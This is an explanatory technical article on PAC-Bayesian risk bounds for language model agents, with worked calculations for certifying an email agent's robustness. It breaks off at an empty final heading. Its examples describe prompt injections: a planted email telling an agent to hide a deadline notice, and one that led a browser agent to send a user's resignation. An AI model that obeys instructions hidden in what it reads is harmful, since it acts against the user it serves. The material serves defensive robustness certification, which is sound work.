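# PAC-Bayesian bounds for language model agents and adversarial robustness

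## What is being certified: agents, failures and unseen cases

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on how often a system chosen using old cases will fail on new ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. "Bayesian" refers to the theorem's two probability distributions, one chosen before seeing the data and one after. The first such bounds, by David McAllester, date from 1998 (Alquier, *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, 2024). Most of the early bounds concerned classifiers, such as programs that sort spam from other mail. The same reasoning applies to a program that reads the mail and then acts on it, provided one can specify exactly what the program is, what counts as a failure and where the new cases come from.

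### An agent that reads mail

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads a task, calls a tool (to search the inbox or send a message, for example), reads the result and repeats until the task ends. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the prompts, tools, memory, checks and control logic through which a model observes its task and acts. A certificate should cover the whole agent policy, the rule by which a language model, with its prompt, tools and decoding settings, turns what it has seen so far into its next action. The same model with two different system prompts counts as two policies, because changing a sentence in the prompt can change the agent's behaviour even when the model's weights stay the same.

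An episode is one complete run of the agent on one scenario, from the first instruction to the end. In a scenario from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an email agent to check for urgent messages. The inbox contains a notice about a contract deadline and a fake marketing email, which contains an instruction to mark the notice as read and leave it out of the summary. This attack is a prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working. The damage can be much worse than a missed deadline. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked a browser agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to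 the chief executive. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found criminals using the method in phishing emails that target both the human reader and the AI assistant.

To count failures one needs a loss, a score between 0 and 1 for each episode, with 1 for failure. For the email agent the loss is 1 if the agent obeys the hidden instruction and 0 if it does not. The risk of a policy is its expected loss on new episodes from a stated distribution of scenarios, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the sample that somebody actually ran. In symbols, with ℓ for the loss, π for the policy and n for the number of episodes:

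R(π) = E[ℓ], the risk, which nobody can observe

r(π) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n, the empirical risk, which anybody can compute

Suppose a developer tests an email agent on n = 10,000 independently drawn scenarios, each with instructions hidden in the mail. The agent obeys them in 200 episodes, so its empirical risk is 2%. This figure is realistic. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues measured success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for attacks that people wrote and revised by hand. For newer models, *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives single-attempt rates of 0.0% to 2.2% on AgentDojo, a standard test set, when the attacks had a fixed target. On the same test set, "near-target" attacks aimed at an incorrect outcome succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4% of cases. Risk depends on both the policy and the distribution, so a figure of 2% means very little unless the distribution is also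 given.

### Why a low failure rate on the tuning scenarios can mislead

Developers usually try many prompts, revise them after looking at the failures, and keep the version with the best score. That score is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts on 100 scenarios, and every prompt has a true risk of 5%. The probability that a given prompt gets through all 100 scenarios without a failure is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the prompts fail independently of one another, about six of the thousand will have no failures. The developer picks one of the six, reports a risk of 0%, and deploys an agent whose true risk is 5%. With 10,000 scenarios, the best of the thousand prompts would typically show a risk of about 4.3%, which is still too low but much closer to the truth. The gap between reported and true risk therefore depends on the number of scenarios and on how widely the developer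 searched, and a useful bound has to account for both.

The same thing happens with real agents. Wang and colleagues let a program revise an agent's harness over several rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the program tuned and scored the harness on the same tasks, the average success rate for a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then used 45 tasks for tuning and 10 for selection, and held back the other 34. On those 34, the average over three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. The original gain was small, and one task among 34 is worth about three points, so this experiment cannot rule out a modest real improvement. In *EMHO* (2026), a study of agents for navigation and manipulation, the tuned harnesses did beat the initial one on held-out tasks, but in several runs the score on the tuning tasks kept rising after the held-out score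 had levelled off or begun to fall. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) explains that with a large enough search budget and a fixed, finite set of tasks, an optimiser can find candidates that raise the measured score but have no effect, or a harmful one, on other tasks.

A developer can respond by setting scenarios aside and testing the final policy on them once. With a PAC-Bayesian bound, the developer can instead use the same sample to choose the policy and to compute the guarantee, because the bound includes a penalty for the search.

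### What "probably approximately correct" means

The phrase covers two uncertainties. "Approximately" means that the policy's risk may be higher than the 2% the developer saw, and the bound limits how much higher. "Probably" refers to the chance that the sample is misleading. Ten thousand scenarios drawn at random might happen to be unusually easy, and any calculation from them would then be too optimistic. The confidence parameter δ is the probability of such a sample that the developer is willing to accept, here 0.05.

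The resulting statement has the form of Alquier's example, a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. Once the developer has settled on a policy, its risk is a fixed number, and the 99% refers to the procedure that produced the limit. If a hundred teams each drew their own 10,000 scenarios, tuned their own agent and computed their own limit with δ = 0.05 (a probability of 95%), on average at most five would get a limit below their agent's true risk, and they couldn't tell this from their own data. A team can reduce the chance of this by choosing a smaller δ, but its limit will be higher.

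### Prior, posterior and the price of moving

For a finite list of candidates, the classical method charges for the search by counting them. Counting breaks down when the candidates are infinitely many, and it is wasteful when the developer had good reason to expect some of them to do better than others. PAC-Bayesian bounds replace the count with a comparison of two distributions over policies. The prior P is a distribution that the developer fixes without looking at the sample used in the bound. The posterior Q is any distribution that the developer chooses after seeing the sample. The KL divergence KL(Q||P), short for Kullback–Leibler, measures how far Q has moved from P:

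KL(Q||P) = sum over policies π of Q(π) · ln( Q(π) / P(π) )

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise.

An example with three policies can be worked out by hand. Policy A is the email agent with its ordinary system prompt. Policy B adds a warning about instructions inside emails, and policy C adds the same warning and a rule that the agent must ask the user before acting on anything an email requests. Before any test, the developer puts half of the prior weight on A and a quarter each on B and C. The developer then runs all three on the 10,000 scenarios. A obeys the hidden instructions in 5% of episodes, B in 3% and C in 2%.

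Suppose the developer now shifts some weight to C and chooses Q = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). A contributes 1/4 · ln(1/2) = −0.173, B contributes 1/4 · ln 1 = 0, and C contributes 1/2 · ln 2 = 0.347. The sum is 0.17 nats. If the developer instead puts all the weight on C, Q is a point-mass posterior. Only C contributes, and the sum is 1 · ln(1 / (1/4)) = ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

| Distribution | Weight on A, B, C | Average empirical risk | KL(Q\|\|P) in nats |
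|---|---|---|---|
| Q left equal to the prior | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3.75% | 0 |
| Q shifted towards C | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 3.00% | 0.17 |
| Point mass on C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00% | 1.39 |

Reducing observed failures increases the posterior's KL divergence from the prior, and McAllester's formula specifies exactly how the bound adds the two together. The divergence also depends on how much prior weight the developer gave C. If C had received only 1%, the point mass on C would have had a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If C had received none, the divergence would be infinite and there would be no bound. For the developer with 1,000 prompts and a uniform prior, selecting the prompt with the fewest observed failures gives a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Searching ten times as many prompts adds only 2.3 nats.

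The words "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where they stand for what somebody believes before and after seeing the evidence. Here Q does not represent belief and need not come from Bayes' rule. A weight of 1/2 on C does not mean that anyone thinks C is the best policy with probability one half. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) explicitly treats its own PAC-Bayes posteriors as products of optimisation, not as updates of belief. P need not reflect anyone's real opinion either, since a poorly chosen prior makes the limit higher but leaves it valid.

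### Three things that go by the name of random

Chance enters an agent's test in three places, and much confusion about these bounds comes from mixing them up.

The agent's 10,000 inboxes are scenarios drawn at random, and δ refers to the randomness of this draw. The draw would be random even if the agent always did the same thing in the same situation.

Token sampling happens inside an episode. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so an agent with a single policy may obey an email on Monday and ignore an identical one on Tuesday. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use the Gumbel-max trick to show that this randomness can be treated as part of the case the agent meets. The trick adds an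 independent random number from a fixed distribution to each token's score, scaled by the sampling temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling. The output is then a fixed function of the prompt, the policy and the noise, and the noise has the same distribution whatever the policy is. The argument also applies to runs of many turns, provided the tools' replies are deterministic or can be written as functions of noise in the same way.

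A policy is drawn from Q before each episode starts. With Q = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), a program picks A, B or C with those probabilities and runs that policy to the end of the episode. This randomised agent is called the Gibbs policy, and the basic PAC-Bayesian bound limits its average risk. Few operators would want to run an agent this way. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) studies judges, which are models that check the output of other models. It uses point-mass posteriors because safety systems typically deploy one fixed judge, and putting all the weight on that judge makes the bound cover it directly. Drawing a policy from Q is separate from sampling tokens, so an email agent that samples at a high temperature is not a Gibbs policy for that reason, and lowering the temperature produces a different policy rather than a point-mass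 posterior.

Scenario chance and token chance can be hard to tell apart in the results. Suppose one agent always obeys on a particular 2% of scenarios and never on the rest, while another has a 2% chance of obeying on every scenario. Both have a risk of 2%. If the developer runs the same 10,000 scenarios again, the first agent fails in exactly the same episodes and looks stable, although a fresh set of scenarios would give a different count. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between questions data noise and the variation between answers to one question prediction noise, and points out that repeated runs on a fixed set of questions reveal only prediction noise. Real models show different mixes of the two. NIST, the US standards institute, found that a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether an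 argument is valid. According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), the models were more consistent on each table problem than on each validity judgement, but their performance varied more between table problems. NIST also separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. PAC-Bayesian risk concerns the wider population.

### What a certificate would be worth

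A certificate is a computed upper limit on risk, together with its confidence level and the distribution it refers to. Suppose the email agent has a certificate of 3% and receives 1,000 emails with hidden instructions a day, one per episode. The operator could plan for an average of at most 30 obeyed instructions a day, and use that to decide whether the agent may send messages by itself or only draft them. OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and a certificate does not provide one, since it limits only the average and does not show which hidden instructions the agent will obey. With a loss of 0 or 1, it also counts a leaked tax document the same as a misfiled newsletter. Unlike a test score, it already accounts for chance in the sample and for the developer's search. Lamb and colleagues also see a practical benefit where labelled safety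 data are scarce, because none of the data has to be withheld from training to certify the result.

The certificate depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the calculation. The episodes must be independent draws from one distribution. The loss must stay between 0 and 1 and must record failures correctly. The developer must have fixed the prior before looking at the sample, and must deploy the policy that the certificate covers, with the same weights, prompt, tools and decoding settings. The mail that arrives after deployment must come from the same distribution as the mail in the test.

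## McAllester's bound: statement, proof and calculation

McAllester's bound puts the observed failures and the KL divergence into one formula. A developer fixes a prior P, draws n episodes independently and scores each with a loss between 0 and 1. In the form that most papers now use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

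R(Q) is the risk of the Gibbs policy and r(Q) its empirical risk, both averaged over policies drawn from Q. The developer can compute everything on the right-hand side after the test.

For the email agent, r(Q) = 0.02, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Suppose tuning has moved the posterior 100 nats away from the prior. For a point-mass posterior, this is about 144 bits, the information in 144 yes-or-no choices. The logarithm is ln(2 · 100/0.05) = ln 4,000 = 8.3, so the numerator is 108.3. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0054, whose square root is 0.074. The limit is therefore 0.02 + 0.074 = 0.094, so the developer, who saw failures in 2% of episodes, can certify a risk of at most 9.4%.

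Almost all of the penalty here comes from the KL divergence, but for a short list of candidates the divergence hardly matters. With the three system prompts A, B and C, the bound is 5.8% when Q equals the prior, 5.1% when Q shifts weight towards C, and 4.2% when Q is a point mass on C, even though the point mass has the largest divergence.

### How the constants came down

McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved two results that lead up to this formula. The first covers a single rule c chosen from a countable list, and its penalty is √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). Its proof needs only a standard tail bound for each rule and a union bound, which adds up the probabilities that the individual tail bounds fail. The second covers a randomised choice of rule, but only when the posterior is the prior restricted to a subset of rules and rescaled.

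A year later, *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the second result to arbitrary posteriors. Its bound had the same form as the present one, except with (5/2) ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n) and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. The journal version, *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003), reduced the extra terms to ln n + 2. McAllester credited the computer scientist Robert Schapire with the idea that simplified and strengthened the theorem, which was to bound the average squared gap between risk and empirical risk directly. The original proof had bounded the average gap.

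Meanwhile, John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter version that compares the two risks using a divergence instead of a difference. In 2004, Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* improved its constants, replacing ln(2n) with ln(2√n) and the denominator n − 1 with n. The modern square-root formula follows from Maurer's result in one line.

For the email agent with a divergence of 100 nats, the 1999 constants give a limit of 10.2%, the 2003 constants 9.6% and the modern constants 9.4%. The later improvements look small because the divergence dominates the sum. Maurer calls his gain unspectacular, but it is larger in terms of confidence. At n = 10,000, a limit that held with a failure probability of 1 in 100 under the older theorem holds with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 under his.

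### The proof

The proof below is Maurer's, with its first step written out separately. It measures the gap between an empirical risk r and a risk R by the binary KL divergence:

kl(r, R) = r · ln(r/R) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − R))

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one with failure probability r and the other with failure probability R. It is zero when r = R and grows as R moves away from r. The lower-case "kl" distinguishes it from KL(Q||P).

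The difficulty is that Q depends on the sample. Standard probability theory limits the gap for a policy that the developer named before the test, and the developer wants a limit for policies chosen because they did well on it. A change-of-measure inequality due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan gets around this. For any function h that assigns a number to each policy,

E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[e^h]

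where E_Q and E_P are averages over policies drawn from Q and from P. To see why, move the divergence to the left. The left-hand side becomes the average under Q of ln(P(π) · e^h(π) / Q(π)). An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and in that average the factor Q(π) cancels and leaves E_P[e^h]. As a check, take the prior (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) on A, B and C and let h be 1, 2 and 4. For the point mass on C the left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is 1.39 + 2.82 = 4.21.

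The inequality needs no assumption about the data. Now set h(π) = n · kl(r(π), R(π)). The right-hand side contains the divergence and the logarithm of one other quantity:

M = E_P[ e^(n · kl(r(π), R(π))) ]

M depends on the sample and the prior but not on Q. The remaining step is to show that M is rarely large.

Take one policy, fixed in advance, with risk R. If the episodes are independent draws from one distribution and each loss is 0 or 1, the number of failures k follows a binomial distribution. The probability of k failures contains the factor R^k · (1 − R)^(n−k), and e^(n · kl(k/n, R)) contains the same factor in its denominator. The two cancel, so the average over samples is

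E_S[ e^(n · kl(r, R)) ] = sum over k from 0 to n of C(n, k) · (k/n)^k · (1 − k/n)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n episodes fail. The unknown risk has disappeared, and the sum depends on n alone. Each term is the probability that an agent with a risk of exactly k/n fails exactly k times. Using Stirling's approximation for factorials, Maurer shows that the sum is at most 2√n once n is at least 8. For n = 10,000 this is 200, and his sharper expression gives about 127. He also shows that the sum is at least √n, so no better analysis of this step could remove the dependence on n.

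This step uses two of the assumptions. The episodes must be independent, or the failure count is not binomial. For example, 100 scenarios copied 100 times each would give 10,000 episodes but far more variation than the formula allows for. The loss must lie in [0, 1] because the binary divergence is undefined outside that range. Fractional losses are allowed because Maurer shows, by convexity, that replacing each one with a coin flip of the same mean can only increase the average.

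The last step bounded an average over samples for each fixed policy, while M is an average over policies for one sample. If the prior P does not depend on the sample, the order of the two averages can be swapped, so the average of M over samples is also at most 2√n. Maurer, in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024), explains that this exchange reduces the whole problem to classical inequalities for a fixed hypothesis, and that priors which depend on the data need a different argument. If the same bound applied to those priors, a developer could test 1,000 prompts, put all the prior weight on the best one, choose the same distribution as posterior and report a divergence of zero, so the search would add nothing to the bound.

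Markov's inequality converts the bound on the average into one that holds with high probability. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 200 can exceed 4,000 in at most 5% of samples. In general, M ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and taking the logarithm gives the term ln(2√n/δ). Maurer considers the use of Markov's inequality the loosest step of the proof.

On a sample where M is that small, the change of measure gives, for every Q,

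E_Q[ n · kl(r(π), R(π)) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)

The binary divergence is convex, so the divergence between the two averages r(Q) and R(Q) is at most the average divergence. Hence

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

This is the Seeger–Langford bound with Maurer's constants. Pinsker's inequality, kl(r, R) ≥ 2(R − r)², lets us replace the left-hand side of the bound with 2(R(Q) − r(Q))². Dividing by two and taking the square root then gives McAllester's form.

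### Why any training method will do

For a single policy chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler and tighter bound. As Alquier presents it, the bound is r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 3.2% for an agent with 200 failures in 10,000 episodes. He points out that it does not apply to the policy with the lowest empirical risk, because that policy depends on the data.

McAllester's bound applies even if the developer chooses Q after seeing the results, because the only random event in the proof is that M turns out small, and M does not depend on Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample is a good one and the inequality holds for every posterior at once. The developer can therefore look at the results as often as they like and choose Q by gradient descent, an automatic prompt optimiser or a hunch, stopping halfway if they wish. They may even choose Q by minimising the right-hand side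 of the bound, as Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) note in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* The proof does not assume that the training method works well or that anyone understands it, which helps when applying the bound to language models.

The search affects McAllester's bound only through the Q it ends with. Suppose a developer picks one of 1,000 prompts, which gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, and that prompt fails in 2% of 10,000 episodes. The bound on its failure rate is then 4.8%, whether the search took an afternoon or a month. But only Q may be chosen after seeing the results. The theorem proved here does not cover a developer who then changes the prior, the loss or δ, or who keeps adding episodes until the limit looks acceptable.

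### The binary KL form

Pinsker's inequality makes the bound easier to read, but for a reliable agent it makes the limit about twice as large. With a KL divergence of 100 nats, the Seeger–Langford bound requires kl(0.02, R) ≤ 108.3/10,000 = 0.0108. No simple formula gives the largest R that satisfies this, but a computer can find it by bisection, which starts with the interval from 0.02 to 1 and repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer. Twenty rounds locate it to within one millionth. The largest R is 0.048, so the limit falls from 9.4% to 4.8% with the same episodes, prior and posterior.

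The reason is that counts of rare events vary less. If an agent fails half the time, its failure rate over 10,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If it fails 2% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.14 points. Pinsker's inequality has to hold at every failure rate, including those near 50%, so McAllester's penalty is the same size whatever the failure rate. The binary divergence adapts to the failure rate. A risk of 9.4% would make kl(0.02, R) about 0.046, more than four times what the bound permits, so the sample rules out that risk by a wide margin. For an agent with an empirical risk of 50%, the two forms nearly agree: McAllester's gives 57.4% and the binary divergence gives 57.3%.

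An approximate solution shows how the limit behaves. Writing B for the right-hand side of the Seeger–Langford bound, Maurer uses the rule

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(2 · r(Q) · B) + 2B

which gives 6.2% for the email agent, looser than the exact 4.8% but already well below 9.4%. The empirical risk now stands inside the square root. If the agent never fails, the root vanishes and the limit shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, a difference that *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) also derives. With no failures in 10,000 episodes and the same 100 nats, McAllester's form gives 7.4% and the binary form 1.1%. Anyone certifying a rare failure should use the binary form. It costs nothing extra, since both hold on the same good samples.

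### Catoni's form

The French statistician Olivier Catoni published another tight version in 2007. For any number β > 0 fixed before the test, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β · r(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−β))

The formula is explicit, so it needs no bisection, and it doesn't contain the term ln(2√n), but the developer has to guess β. For the email agent, β = 1 gives a bound of 4.7%, slightly better than the binary form. A poor guess such as β = 0.1 gives 12.8%, which is worse than McAllester's bound. The best value would be about 0.88, but the developer can work that out only after seeing the failure rate and the divergence.

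Picking β at that point would break the guarantee, because each value of β has its own set of misleading samples. The developer can instead list ten values in advance and give each a tenth of δ. This adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the numerator, less than the 5.3 nats that ln(2√n) contributes at n = 10,000. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives a version of Catoni's bound from the Seeger–Langford bound. This version has an added logarithmic term in n, but it holds for all values of the parameter at once, so the developer can optimise the parameter freely.

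Foong and colleagues looked for the tightest bound that this style of proof can give. They considered a general theorem in which any convex function can replace the binary divergence, and showed that, for a given sample and posterior, no choice of function gives a tighter bound than Catoni's form with the best β. The value of Catoni's form at that β equals the binary KL bound with ln(2√n) deleted. Langford asked in 2002 whether a valid bound can reach this value in general, and the question is still open. The answer would hardly matter for the email agent, because deleting the term lowers the limit only from 4.8% to 4.7%. The term matters more in small samples, adding 0.08 to the right-hand side of the Seeger–Langford bound with 30 episodes and 0.0005 with 10,000.

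### A comparison on language model judges

Lamb and colleagues computed several of these bounds for the same set of language model judges. They used the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all parameter values, and they prove that it equals the Seeger–Langford bound when the logarithmic terms match. Square-root bounds of McAllester's type were looser by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Two other families, the quasiconvex and inversion bounds, were looser by about 6.9 percentage points.

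The order is different for the email agent. McAllester's form is 4.6 percentage points above the binary form, while the other two families, at 5.4%, are only about 0.6 points above it. Lamb and colleagues attribute the poor results of those two families to a penalty that scales with √(KL/n), but McAllester's penalty scales that way too. A likelier explanation is that both families follow from kl(r, R) ≥ (R − r)²/(2R), which Foong and colleagues list as an alternative to Pinsker's inequality. It is stronger than Pinsker's when R is below 25% and weaker when R is above 25%. The average for the judges must therefore include certificates above 25%, whereas an agent that fails in 2% of episodes is below that threshold. A ranking of bounds from one application does not hold for another with a different failure rate. The binary KL form avoids this problem because it is at least as tight as the other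 three.

### How the limit moves with the sample and the divergence

The table keeps the failure rate at 2% and δ at 0.05, and varies the number of episodes and the divergence.

| Episodes n | KL(Q\|\|P) in nats | McAllester | Binary KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.1% | 15.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
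| 10,000 | 1,000 | 24.5% | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 72.7% | 67.1% |

The limit depends mostly on the ratio of the divergence to the number of episodes. Multiplying both by ten barely changes the limit, as the first row and the row for 1,000 nats show. With the divergence held at 100 nats, ten times as many episodes cuts McAllester's penalty by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. The binary form improves more at first, by a factor of 4.9 between 1,000 and 10,000 episodes, and then slows towards the same rate.

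The binary form can certify the same risk with far fewer test episodes than McAllester's form. With a KL divergence of 100 nats and an observed failure rate of 2%, a developer needs about 8,900 episodes to certify a risk of at most 5% with the binary form, compared with about 61,000 with McAllester's. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 3.9 nats and raises the binary form's limit from 4.79% to 4.85%, so a developer has little reason to accept a one-in-twenty chance of a misleading sample.

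The calculation can also be reversed to find the largest divergence the email agent can have at n = 10,000 for a given limit. A limit of 5% allows 10 nats with McAllester's form and 113 with the binary form, and a limit of 10% allows 120 and 504. McAllester's bound becomes vacuous, with a limit of 100%, at about 19,200 nats. The binary form never reaches 100%, because the agent succeeded in some episodes, but at the same divergence it gives 87%, which is too high to help anyone decide whether to let an agent send mail.

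A total of 19,200 nats is about 27,700 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. A long system prompt fits into that, but a language model's billions of weights, at 16 bits each, take up gigabytes. A developer who tunes weights can get a useful certificate only by choosing the prior and the form of the tuned policy so that the divergence stays small.

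## Turning agent runs into a valid sample and a valid loss

The proof of McAllester's bound assumes n independent losses between 0 and 1, but an agent's log does not come in that form. One run of the email agent may contain a hundred model calls and tool replies, and the developer has to decide which of them count as separate observations and which outcomes count as failures. A mistake in either decision can make a certificate false even when the arithmetic looks correct.

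### Why n counts episodes

Steps within a run depend on one another because the agent reads its own history. If it accepts a hidden instruction at step 12, the instruction stays in the context and later steps are likely to go wrong too. Separate runs are independent if the tester draws each scenario independently, starts each run with an empty context and restores the mailbox between runs. Dependence within a run doesn't invalidate the bound, because the bound uses only one number from each run, its loss.

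Suppose a developer runs 100 episodes of 100 steps with a single policy chosen beforehand, so the KL divergence is zero. In two episodes the agent accepts the hidden instruction at once, and every step counts as a failure. That makes 200 bad steps out of 10,000, or 2%. The binary KL form gives a limit of 2.6% with n = 10,000 and 11.0% with n = 100, the correct count. The 2.6% limit is invalid because an agent that fails this way in 3% of episodes has a 42% chance of failing in at most two of 100. The developer would then certify a risk of 2.6% or less, although δ allows a false certificate at most 5% of the time. At a divergence of 100 nats, the limit is 4.8% with n = 10,000 and 69% with n = 100.

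Milder dependence also reduces the effective sample size. If failures at any two steps of the same episode have a correlation of 0.1, the average over the 10,000 steps varies as much as an average over about 920 independent steps. A developer could try to correct for this by estimating the correlation, but using the number of episodes as the sample size requires no estimate.

Whole episodes can also depend on one another. An agent may keep notes between runs, two runs may share a mailbox, or the tester may write the next scenario after watching the last one fail. Shared templates can also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a program generates the 10,000 scenarios by filling in 50 email templates. If the developer only wants to cover mail built from those templates, and each scenario picks one at random, the draws are independent and n is 10,000. If the templates are themselves meant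 as a sample of the attacks that exist, n is 50, and an observed failure rate of 2% supports an upper limit on the true rate of about 16%.

### Token sampling as outside noise

The proof compares all policies on one sample, drawn without regard to which policy the developer will choose. Scenarios are drawn this way, but sampled tokens do not seem to be, because the agent draws them from probabilities that depend on its policy. Changing the system prompt therefore changes the distribution of the data. Zhu and colleagues remove this dependence with the Gumbel-max trick, which has a short derivation.

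Let s_v be the model's score for token v and T the sampling temperature. Ordinary sampling picks v with probability w_v / (sum of all w_u), where w_v = e^(s_v/T). The trick instead draws an independent number ξ_v for each token from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and picks the token with the largest s_v/T + ξ_v. To see that the two methods agree, define t_v = e^(−(s_v/T + ξ_v)). Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives

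P(t_v > t) = e^(−w_v · t)

so t_v behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at rate w_v. The largest total belongs to the token with the smallest t_v, the alarm that rings first. The probability that v rings first is

∫ w_v · e^(−w_v · t) · (product over u ≠ v of e^(−w_u · t)) dt = w_v / (sum of all w_u)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is the ordinary sampling probability.

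Once the noise is fixed, the choice of next word depends only on the policy. Suppose the next word is "reply", with a score of 2, or "forward", with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the model picks "reply" 88% of the time. If the noise is 0.1 for "reply" and 2.5 for "forward", the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, and the model picks "forward". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the scores, so the same noise gives totals of 4.1 and 2.5, and the model picks "reply".

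The same argument applies to a whole response. The noise determines the first token, the scores at the second position depend on that token, and so on up to the maximum length. The response is therefore a function g(x, ξ; π) of the scenario x, a table ξ with one noise number for every position and vocabulary entry, and the policy π. In the proof, the pair (x, ξ) is the data point, and its distribution is the same for every policy. The proof doesn't require storing the table or changing the sampler. It works with any sampler that turns external random numbers into tokens, and the Gumbel version has a convenient formula.

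### One run or many per scenario

A developer can run each scenario once or several times. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for n scenarios with k runs each. They write it as a lower limit on reward. For a loss between 0 and 1 it becomes an upper limit on risk, which with probability at least 1 − δ holds for every policy in a finite class:

R(π) ≤ r(π) + (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C(π) · ln 2 + 2 · ln C(π) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

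C(π) is the description length of the policy π, the number of bits needed to rebuild it using a decoder fixed in advance. It replaces the KL divergence of a point-mass posterior.

The proof splits the gap between the risk and the empirical risk (the observed failure rate) into an extrinsic and an intrinsic error. Let m(x) be the policy's expected loss on scenario x. The extrinsic error is the difference between the risk and the average of m over the n test scenarios. The intrinsic error is the difference between that average and the empirical risk. For a single policy, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the extrinsic error because the n scenarios are independent. With the scenarios fixed, it also bounds the intrinsic error because the nk runs are independent. The proof assigns each policy a share of δ proportional to its prior weight and divides that share equally between the two errors. A union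 bound then makes the result hold for all policies at once.

For the email agent, a description length of 130 bits is about 100 nats. With 10,000 scenarios and 2% failures, the theorem gives a bound of 16.4% for one run per scenario, 12.8% for four runs and 10.1% for 64.

Averaging the k runs of each scenario into a single loss is more direct and gives a tighter limit. The n averages are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the risk as their expected value, so the ordinary bounds apply to them without an intrinsic term. The email agent therefore keeps its limits of 9.4% and 4.8% even for k = 1. The split still shows where the uncertainty comes from.

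In both arguments, n is the number of scenarios. A developer who runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each has 10,000 episodes, but n is still 1,000, and at 100 nats the binary form gives 15.8%. The bound has to hold even if the ten runs of a scenario repeat one another.

Someone with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on new scenarios. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a bound with a similar two-part form. If every run uses the same amount of the budget, one run per prompt is best. If a new prompt uses r times as much as an extra run, with r greater than 1, the paper's rule sets the number of runs per prompt to r^(2/3), which is four when r is eight. The paper also gives a version that sets the number to √(r × variance between runs / variance between prompts). This version suits agents better,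 because it gives a single run when failures depend only on the scenario.

Sometimes scenarios are plentiful but running them takes substantial resources. Zhu and colleagues show that a developer who trained on n prompts can estimate the empirical reward from a random subsample of n₀, which loosens the bound by √(ln(3/δ)/(2n₀)). For a subsample of 4,096 prompts, this is 2.2 percentage points. The developer must choose the policy before drawing the subsample.

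### Tools that answer back

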